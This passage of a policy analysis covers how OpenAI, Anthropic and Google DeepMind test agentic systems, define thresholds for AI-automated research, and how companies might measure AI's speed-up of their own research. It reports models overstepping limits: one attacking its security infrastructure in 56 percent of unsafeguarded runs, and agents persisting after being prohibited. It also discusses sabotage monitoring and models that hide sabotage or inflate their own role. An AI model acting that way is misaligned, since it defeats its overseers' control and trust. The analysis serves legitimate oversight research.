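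OpenAI had promised on 18 August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments in which its models operate. It appears not to have published a revised version by late November 2026, so it seems to have released its first Critical model under a text it had expected to update first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, deals with legal requirements and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

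OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the company should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and reported that a framework to codify this was in progress. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release. At each stage, OpenAI judges the protections against both what the model can do and what it has access to. OpenAI had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

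### When an unchanged model needs a new assessment

The Preparedness Framework already lets a change to the system reopen an assessment. It covers any new agent system that substantially extends what AI can do, including one that only employees use. It also covers changes to an existing model's deployment, such as "significant new features", if they mean the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. Deciding which changes are significant is difficult.

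Memory can clearly affect what a system is able to do. It accounts for most of the difference between ARC Prize's two results, and a company could add it in a routine software update. In a threshold assessment, testers would repeat the longest tasks after such a change, because those are the tasks on which a model with poor memory is most likely to lose track of its earlier work and fail.

New tools extend what a system can attempt. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up where it could run code, and the model wrote its own planners, search programs and small software libraries for the games. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Testers who check only the tools engineers supplied may therefore miss those the system builds for itself.

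Giving an agent more permissions can raise the risk without improving any test score. Suppose an agent finds a serious flaw in a copy of a company's software on an isolated machine. If the company then gives the agent the password to the live server, the capability result still holds, but a mistake could now do real damage, so the company needs to reassess the safeguards.

A system can make more attempts if it has a larger computing budget or more agents. If one attempt to find a usable flaw succeeds 2 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Real attempts are not fully independent. The true figure could be lower because copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws, or higher if the agents divide the work and share what they learn. A company that plans to run 100 agents together therefore has to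 test them as a group.

The least obvious change is to switch off safeguards for a test. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do, and for using the best available settings and supporting software. The tested system therefore has less protection than the released product. OpenAI's later checks suggested that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, an assessment of those products could have found them safe and still missed the danger from the test itself. A company should therefore assess how well such a test is isolated and monitored before it begins.

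OpenAI afterwards built a test of whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now clarifies that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

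On 29 September, OpenAI made several of these changes at once when it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, works on recurring tasks and can delegate to other agents. OpenAI retested how the agents behave and whether its safeguards still worked. The safeguards blocked 92 percent of attempts at exploit development and red-teaming, the same share as in OpenAI's coding product.

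The behavioural tests show that it is hard to guess which changes matter. The time Astra had for a task made little difference to how often it persisted with an action after a warning had prohibited it. It did so in 17.2 percent of runs with a simulated budget of four minutes and in 15.0 percent with a budget of a year. The number of tasks mattered more. When OpenAI placed ten other tasks instead of five between an agent's first and last tasks, the share of runs with a moderate breach of the agent's authority rose from 8.6 to 19.7 percent. None of the breaches was severe.

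OpenAI published no new capability tests for dots and carried over Astra's ratings of Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. This is reasonable for cybersecurity, since Critical is the highest level. In biology and chemistry, however, the Critical level includes a model that completes the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to tools and equipment, so better tools could bring a system closer to that level with the same model. The appendix on dots also gives no rating for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI had rated Astra below High. OpenAI described multi-agent set-ups and persistence as nothing new, so it may have had good reason to think that dots added little, but it published no results that would let readers check this.

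### Assessing the company that runs the model

Even a thorough test of a product cannot show whether a company applies its safeguards everywhere. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its frontier models and its most advanced training runs. The company acknowledged in August that this had left out some runs that used tools. An assessor could have found this gap only by checking which models were running, what they could access and which monitors covered them.

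METR, best known for testing individual models, has moved towards assessments of this kind and has also worked inside Anthropic. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR is to make two assessments, one of whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and one of how well the company monitors them. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and question the engineers responsible.

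With that access, METR can compare how a company says its safeguards work with how they actually work. It might take a serious failure that a model could plausibly commit during training, trace what the model could reach, and check whether a monitor would raise an alarm and whether anyone would respond in time. The same model could pass in one part of the company and fail in another. The assessment is therefore more informative than a model score but harder to reduce to a threshold, because the result is a judgement about many arrangements at once.

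METR's work at OpenAI will not cover the whole company, since both assessments focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It also depends on the access OpenAI chooses to give, although the company has committed to independent assessments under an agreement with the White House. These assessments take too long to repeat for every new feature, so OpenAI still has to decide which changes its own staff should test.

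### Where testing stops

A sceptic can reasonably object that system-level testing has no natural limit. One model with six features, each with three possible settings, can form 3^6, or 729, systems. Running a single benchmark on all of them would cost more than $12 million at $17,000 each, roughly the price of Astra's cheapest run on ARC-AGI-3. Users can also add tools that the company has never seen, and OpenAI regards any one-time test as only a lower bound on capability.

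A company could avoid the problem by measuring the model alone. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared industry thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Measuring perplexity requires no tools, memory or agents, so testers know when they have finished.

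But perplexity misses the changes that make system-level testing necessary. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Astra's perplexity on a fixed text would have been the same whichever of ARC Prize's set-ups it then played in. Altman and Brockman propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which still require someone to choose a set-up.

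A better answer to the objection is to test the strongest realistic set-up first, with some margin, and then sort later changes by size. The Preparedness Framework takes roughly this approach by covering only "significant" changes and having an internal group of OpenAI's leaders decide ambiguous cases. A company could make the rule more specific, as in this invented example.

| Size of change | Examples | Response |
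|---|---|---|
| Small | Reworded instructions, a new screen layout | Record it for the next regular review |
| Medium | Longer memory, a larger computing budget, a new tool with limited access | Repeat a short set of sensitive tests |
| Large | Live internet access, many agents working together, a safeguard removed | Repeat the full assessment before making the change |

The weakness of this approach is that a company has to guess the size of a change before testing it. OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 before it found that two settings would triple them. The short tests guard against such surprises, because the company reclassifies a medium change as large if it moves a result by more than an agreed margin. The company can keep these tests short by choosing a few tasks that the system currently narrowly fails, since those are the most likely to reveal an improvement.

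Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each raised a system's success rate by a tenth would together multiply it by 2.6, although none would seem worth a new assessment. Regular reviews limit this drift. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under European rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if further training changes their capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. A product that changes every week could change a lot in six months, so a company could also require a review after a fixed number of updates.

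## Thresholds for AI that does AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have between them defined thresholds for AI research automation by a model's skill, by the replacement of a job and by the company's pace of progress. Anthropic rewrote its threshold three times in 2026. Suppose a company starts to improve its AI twice as fast as before, although none of its models could take over a researcher's job. One model writes most of the code, another monitors experiments overnight and restarts the ones that crash, and a third prepares data. People still choose what to try and interpret the results. Whether this company has crossed the threshold depends on which definition its policy uses.

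### A junior researcher at Anthropic

Anthropic added AI research to its thresholds in October 2024, because AI that sped up AI development might create new risks faster than the company could evaluate and address them. The following March it split the threshold into two levels, which remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A model would reach the lower level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach the upper level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which combines growth in training computation with improved methods that use it more efficiently.

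Anthropic would treat the upper level as reached if it observed or projected 1,000-fold progress within one year in the world's most capable model. This is roughly two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate. Anthropic estimated that over that period training computation grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training were worth another 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year, or 35 × 35 over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

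Anthropic's policy therefore already contained a measure of pace in 2025. The number was uncertain because the last of its three factors was an informal estimate. If Anthropic had used 2 instead of 3 for that factor, the threshold would have been about 550-fold, and with 4 it would have been about 2,200-fold. Because the definition concerned the world's most capable model, Anthropic could also have doubled its own pace without meeting it, as long as a rival's model remained more capable.

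At the lower of the two levels, Anthropic mainly feared that AI systems would sabotage the company's work from inside. It promised to argue in writing that it had identified the risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. At the upper level, it promised at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model's weights.

Anthropic could rule out both levels if a model failed an easier test, made up of software tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. If the model passed, the question stayed open, and Anthropic had no equally simple test to settle it. In February 2026, the company judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level. But in its notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out this level was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.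 It published a report on the model's sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

Any threshold that describes a whole job is hard to assess. A junior researcher writes code, but also notices when a result looks wrong and works out which colleague to ask about it. A model may be far better than the researcher at coding and much worse at spotting errors. Whether it can "fully automate" the job depends on the part it does worst, and the company may not discover which part that is until it hands over the whole job.

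### From a model to a pace

Two weeks after its judgement on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced both levels with a single threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The threshold covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it expects models to be strongest in that field and finds it easier to assess. The company would treat the threshold as crossed once it judged that a model could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

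This definition kept the doubled pace from the old upper level but dropped the figure of 1,000. Anthropic moved the danger of sabotage to a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets. To apply it, Anthropic has to look at how it uses a system and whether the system could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. It no longer has to decide whether a model is as good as a junior researcher, but it also lost an earlier warning about research automation. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, and the July version repeats the remark without adding any.

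Readers soon noticed that the threshold was ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubles the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve, or that AI doubles researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of improvement, so evidence that employees get twice as much done would not show that the company had met the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) did more than settle this ambiguity. It split the threshold into two conditions, either of which is enough: models that could replace the whole research staff, or a doubled pace of progress that probably results from research automation. It also changed the baseline for measuring progress from the years 2018 to 2024 to the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic described the update as minor on its website, but acknowledged "some substantive changes"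 to this threshold in the policy's change log.

Under version 3.0, managers at the company in the example could have argued that no single model had compressed two years of progress into one, because several tools and many people had done so together. That argument fails under version 3.1, because the pace route does not require any particular model to be responsible.

### Version 3.4, condition by condition

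Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps both routes but makes the pace route harder to satisfy. The wording may change again, because Anthropic was considering another update in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

One way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for its models to be able to "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost, say, $1 billion a year, the models could cost up to $5 billion. Anthropic would not have to dismiss anyone, because the models need only be able to replace the staff. The company refers to "models" in the plural, so several specialised models could qualify together. Models that do 95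 percent of the work but leave people to choose the research directions would not qualify this way, however much faster the company moves as a result.

The pace route begins with a doubling in the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", so a large gain in one skill, such as coding, is not enough. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a company that triples both the computation it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year. Its normal progress is ninefold a year, so at double the rate it would achieve 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

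Version 3.4 requires the rate to be double each of two baselines. One is the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, as in version 3.1. The other, added in July, is the fastest pace it has observed over at least three model generations without such contributions. Requiring three generations prevents one unusually fast generation from setting the baseline. The invented cases below, with all figures given as yearly gains, show what each baseline excludes.

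| Case | Fastest earlier pace | Expected pace without AI | Actual pace | Doubled under 3.1? | Doubled under 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up steady progress | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes | Yes |
| AI makes up for a shortage of chips | 9-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | Yes | No |
| Company buys far more chips | 9-fold | 16-fold | 81-fold | No | No |

In the second case, the company moves twice as fast as it would without AI, since 3 × 3 is 9, but no faster than it once did. Anthropic changed the threshold in July to exclude this situation, which had come up in discussions, where overall progress is constant or slowing but would be far slower without AI. It reasoned that if other factors keep holding progress back, the existing trend may continue. Anthropic intends the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", a cycle in which AI speeds up AI development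 by more and more, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's reasoning is sound about preparation time, because steady progress leaves a company as long as before to build safeguards. The historical baseline is also easier to check, since nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. But the company with the chip shortage now depends on AI for half its pace. If the shortage ended and its pace without AI returned to ninefold, the same models could raise its pace to 81-fold almost at once. The company would get no warning of this jump from the threshold unless it had forecast the end of the shortage.

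A forecast can satisfy the threshold, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. This guards against evidence that arrives too late, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgement, as the policy does not specify how likely the doubling must be or how soon it must come. The policy also no longer refers to the world's most capable model, and does not state whose progress counts. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold based on its expectations for future models and "our overall rate of progress", according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

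Anthropic must also find it "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering. This excludes a doubling that comes only from more staff, more computation or a general rise in productivity. "Plausible" is a low standard, which is sensible because a company that hired people, bought chips and adopted AI in the same year can hardly prove which of them caused the doubling. The policy's shorter summary of this route is not quite consistent with this wording, as it requires reasons that "likely" relate to automation.

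Finally, the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration", whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". This excludes one-off gains. If the company in the example doubled its pace by automating all its coding, it may stay at that pace for years without meeting the threshold. It would meet the threshold if each new model took over more of the research and so helped to produce the next one sooner.

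### OpenAI's assistant and its fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. METR quoted both levels in December 2025, and OpenAI appears not to have revised them by late November 2026.

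A model can reach OpenAI's High level without replacing any researchers, because the assistant in the definition works alongside them. The level also depends on the model's effect on the company, not on its test results. A model that solved every engineering test but took so long to instruct that researchers avoided it would not be High. The definition's weakness is that no company has ever given every researcher such an assistant, so OpenAI has no record of how much more a company would achieve with them. Its pace probably would not double, because the new assistants would share the same supply of computers. A company could therefore reach High well before it came near Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High.

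A Critical model is one capable of "recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators would be enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could exist before the pace of research changes. The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The company would have to sustain the faster pace for several months.

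A fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. In Anthropic's example, a company that normally makes ninefold progress in a year would make 81-fold progress at double the pace. At five times the pace, it would make about 59,000-fold progress (9^5). A company could run at four times its 2024 pace indefinitely without meeting the lagging indicator.

OpenAI could also make a lot of progress before the indicator is confirmed. If "several months" means three, the company would by then have made 65 weeks (13 × 5), or about 15 months, of progress at the 2024 rate. Only then would the halt that its framework requires for Critical models begin. The leading indicator is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI does not specify what a research scientist agent would have to do to be superhuman. A company could also disagree with its critics about what counts as a generation, especially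 if it started to release smaller improvements more often.

The lagging indicator does not quite match the definition it accompanies. A company where people still set the research priorities could reach five times its former pace and count as having fully automated AI research when it had not. This mistake matters little for a safety policy, since such a company would need strong safeguards either way.

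### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has separate levels for accelerating AI development and for automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at about the same total cost.

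The acceleration level is a lagging indicator, because a model reaches it only after the model has been used and progress has sped up. Google DeepMind does not specify how much acceleration counts as substantial, which years the historical rates come from, or whether it means its own progress or the whole field's. A doubling would probably count and a 5 percent gain probably would not, but there is no way to tell for anything in between.

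The lateness is odd given the danger. Google DeepMind describes the risk as misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, which could lead others to obtain powerful AI unsafely. If the company used such a model only for customer service, it would see no acceleration and the level would not apply, even though a thief could use the model for AI research. The automation level partly covers this gap because it concerns what a model can do, however it is used.

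In Google DeepMind's threshold, "any team" could mean every team at the company or at least one of them. The first reading is more natural, and it brings the threshold close to Anthropic's, which covers its entire research staff. On the second, a model would meet the threshold if it could replace one small team whose work is unusually routine. On either reading, Google DeepMind's cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's. If a team costs $10 million a year, models that did its work for $40 million would satisfy Anthropic's cost limit but not Google DeepMind's. Because the price of a given AI capability tends to fall, Anthropic's looser limit gives an earlier warning in practice.

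Other companies combine replacement and pace differently. In the wording METR collected, Microsoft's most severe level requires a model to automate the whole research process at "a fraction of human labor costs" and to greatly accelerate research. Magic's policy requires only a dramatic acceleration or the replacement of high-level researchers. Amazon requires full automation. Meta has no threshold for automated research and considers it only when assessing other dangers, because it might strengthen a model's other capabilities.

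Accepting either condition is better than requiring both, because each catches a case the other misses. The company in the example meets the condition on pace, but its models can't replace its researchers. Another company might have models that could replace its researchers, but so few chips that its pace barely changes. Those models would be dangerous if someone with more chips stole them. Microsoft's wording would miss both companies.

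### Precise numbers without an agreed unit

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks. They assessed thresholds together with risk tolerance, under the heading "risk analysis and evaluation", where the median score was 17 percent. A company that copied the best of its peers on every criterion in this area would have scored 39 percent, the lowest such figure of the study's four areas. The equivalent figure for governance was 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow their governance from older industries, while analysing AI risks may need methods still in development.

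These scores are for whole frameworks, so they do not rank the three companies' thresholds for research automation, but the reasons behind them apply to those thresholds too. Stelling and colleagues criticise companies for using subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition, to define the risk they will tolerate. Google DeepMind's "substantially" has the same fault, as did Anthropic's "dramatic" wherever the company gave no number for it.

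By this standard, Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's one fifth are improvements. But neither "aggregate capabilities" nor a "generational" improvement has an agreed unit, which makes both numbers imprecise. Two evaluators could apply Anthropic's definition to the same models and disagree about whether progress had doubled, because one measured test scores and the other measured the length of task that a model can complete. Version 2.2 did have a unit, effective computation, but its value depended partly on an informal guess.

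Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They point out that, without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a weakened commitment from a sensible adaptation. Anthropic keeps such a log, which lets outsiders see that the company narrowed its threshold in July, judge the argument about constant or slowing progress, and dispute the change. The log does not make the July wording easier to apply.

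### The example under each wording

To apply all the wordings to the company in the example, suppose that it used to produce a new generation of models every 20 weeks, in line with the industry's usual pace, and now takes 10. Its staff and its supply of chips have grown no faster than before. None of its models could replace even a junior researcher, and all of them together could not replace the research staff.

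| Threshold | What it describes | Does the company meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, lower level | A job replaced | No |
| Anthropic 2.2, upper level | The pace of the world's most capable model | Yes, if the company leads the field |
| Anthropic 3.0 | A model's effect on pace | Unclear, since no single model is responsible |
| Anthropic 3.1 and 3.4, replacement route | Jobs replaced | No |
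| Anthropic 3.1, pace route | Pace | Yes, if the trend could accelerate further |
| Anthropic 3.4, pace route | Pace | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely |
| OpenAI High | The value of an added assistant | Probably |
| OpenAI Critical, leading indicator | A model's skill | No |
| OpenAI Critical, lagging indicator | The company's pace | No, since 10 weeks is more than 4 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace | Probably, if a doubling is substantial |
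| Google DeepMind, automation | Jobs replaced | No |

The company does not meet any threshold that requires a job to be replaced or a model to be superhuman. It probably meets OpenAI's High level. Giving each researcher one assistant would be unlikely to double the company's pace, so tools that do double it presumably help at least as much. However, OpenAI refers to "the model's impact", so it is unclear, as with Anthropic's version 3.0, whether a gain shared by several models counts.

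Thresholds for pace apply to the company as a whole, so they leave it unclear which model needs the safeguards. Anthropic's policy gives the status of "highly capable" to a model that crosses the research-automation threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and its public version omits important information, Anthropic must have an outside organisation review the fuller text. In the example, however, the company's pace crosses the threshold, but no single model does. Read literally, the policy would let a company meet the threshold without having a highly capable model, and so without needing an outside review. Anthropic could close this gap by giving the status to every model that contributes substantially to its research.

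## Measuring how much AI speeds up an organisation's research

To apply a threshold for its pace of development, a company has to know how fast its development is going and how much of that speed comes from AI. Benchmark scores measure neither, because they usually come from a model working alone on well-defined tasks, whereas research involves vague goals and long projects that depend on one another. Most AI companies already keep records that provide better evidence, such as accounts, computing logs and the history of changes to their code, although the figures in each can also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

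### What a company can record

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for this purpose. Most of these researchers work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Some of the metrics concern how much of the research AI carries out, and others concern the pace of progress or how well people still oversee the work.

The simplest experiments give an AI system research tasks, such as reproducing a published paper or picking the more promising of two ideas. Most existing tests cover software engineering and neglect the choice of what to study. Rising scores show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. A more informative experiment gives the same tasks to people alone, to AI alone, and to people working with AI. If AI alone does best, people may no longer add much. If the mixed teams do best, this shows that human oversight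 still improves the results only if the people corrected the AI's mistakes, rather than doing a separate half of the task. Such experiments require expensive experts, and the results are hard to compare from year to year because the participants differ.

A company can also measure how much computation it needs to reach a fixed score. If it needs half as much as last year, its methods are twice as efficient. This tracks progress directly, but it can't separate AI's contribution from that of better data, a researcher's good idea or a method that happens to work better at larger scale. It also doesn't measure the best score a model can reach, which could stay at 75 percent while the computation needed to score 50 percent falls every year.

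Records of how researchers spend their working time show more directly what AI has changed. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, such as writing code, designing an experiment, instructing an AI assistant or checking its output. If researchers used to spend half the week writing code, and now spend a tenth of it writing code and a third checking AI's work, the process has clearly changed, but research has not necessarily become faster. The records also miss the thinking people do away from a screen, and a change in the company's priorities could produce a similar shift. Staff may reasonably object to being tracked.

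Data on spending is easier to collect. As AI takes over work from people, computing should make up a larger share of research spending. But that share also rises when chips become more expensive or the company does a larger training run. If a company spends $1 billion on staff and $4 billion on computing, a doubling of chip prices raises computing's share from 80 to 89 percent, even if AI does no more of the work. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend also recording what the computing is used for. If the company's own AI agents use a growing amount of computing relative to its customers, business growth is unlikely to explain the increase.

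The number of researchers is, on its own, a poor measure of how much AI has automated research. A drop suggests automation, but the number can also rise while research is being automated. As long as some parts of the work still need people, AI can make those people more valuable, so a company might keep hiring until automation is nearly complete.

The remaining metrics concern oversight, meaning how well people understand the research and can correct it. Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight a company needs from the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen the gap by increasing the first and reducing the second. In one test, the company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed-off copy of its research environment and counts how often its monitoring detects the sabotage. This measures the monitoring but does not show whether a model would attempt sabotage without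 being told to. The company can also log real attempts, although it will miss any that a model hides successfully. A list of the actions AI may take without human approval is easy to produce, but it records only the rules, and in practice someone may be approving every request without reading it.

Counts of defects in AI-written code are easy to misread. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and careful reviewers catch 40. If the reviewers then become so busy that they catch only 20 out of 50, recorded defects halve while the number missed rises from 10 to 30. Chan and colleagues would guard against this by sampling outputs at random, recording how closely someone reviewed each one, and continuing to count defects that turn up later.

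Companies would collect most of this data themselves. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, but also has an incentive to exaggerate it because strong results are useful for marketing. Some of the data, especially on computing, is also too commercially sensitive to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and that outside organisations check it.

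### Developers who felt faster

Asking staff how much AI helps them is easier than any of these methods, and companies often do it. The best-known reason to be cautious about their answers is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own software projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools for each task. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

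METR described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and it is not a guide to the effect of late-2026 tools. It does show how much people can misjudge their own speed, since these developers were off by a factor of about 1.4.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it could not get a reliable estimate of how much AI sped up their work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes it look less helpful than it is. This problem grows as AI becomes more useful, because fewer developers are willing to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could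 not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

METR still hopes to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and to make more use of observational data and carefully worded questionnaires. In one such questionnaire, which METR (2026) reported in May, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. The estimate for value may be lower than the one for speed because people spend some of the time they save on less important work.

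The same respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind. This suggests that people's answers depend partly on what they have read about the subject.

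AI companies' internal surveys have produced much higher numbers. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median employee reported producing four times as much with AI. This could mean finishing the same work in a quarter of the time, finishing four times as many tasks, or producing four times as much value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to define the quantity more precisely, to report what its leaders believed and why, and ideally to have a third party run the survey. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and people's poor record at judging such things.

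By October 2026, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model were reporting a roughly 12-fold gain in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this was double the figure for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is different from the company's.

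A survey can still be useful for comparing groups. If safety researchers consistently report much smaller gains than the people who train new models, safety work may be falling behind, even if both groups exaggerate. Comparisons over time are less reliable because people may be overenthusiastic about a new tool and later take it for granted, so the size of the exaggeration can change between surveys.

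### The figures companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures that do not depend directly on how productive staff feel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the share of the company's merged code (code accepted into its shared code base) that Claude wrote. In September 2026, the company added an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

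| Measure | Result | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80 percent in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1 percent in February 2026, 26 percent in August | Anthropic, using its own models |
| OpenAI's automated research intern | Reached by September 2026 | OpenAI |

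The three measures track different things, and OpenAI's tracks capability. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Readers therefore cannot tell from the announcement of an intern how much of OpenAI's research the system does or how much sooner the next model will arrive.

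Anthropic's two figures describe how it uses AI, but AI's share of the work can rise without speeding up research. If people lead 74 projects at a company, and Claude then starts and leads 26 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share of projects rises from zero to 26 percent, but the original 74 are no further along. In Anthropic's figure, the work that Claude "leads" also includes work that people supervise.

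Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution is practical because there is too much work for people to read. But a model that overrates its own role would inflate the share, and switching to a newer rating model could change the share even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models. A company that does this could have people independently rate a random sample, and have each new rating model rescore some of the old work.

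The share of code that Claude writes has a similar weakness. If Claude writes 80 percent of the code, the company may be producing the same amount as before while people write a fifth as much by hand, or five times as much while people write the same amount by hand. The total amount of code is therefore more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If both figures count code in the same way and Claude's share was exactly 80 percent, people were writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as they used to (20 percent of 8). That is hard to believe, so Claude's share was probably well above 80 percent.

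Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Researchers think, read, plan and talk to each other as well as write code, so writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how the eightfold rise would affect a researcher's total output. He stresses that the conclusion is his own and that some colleagues disagree.

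Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula from economics that raises each input to a power reflecting its importance and then multiplies the results together. He assumes that researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the new code is as useful per line as the old. An eightfold increase in code then multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

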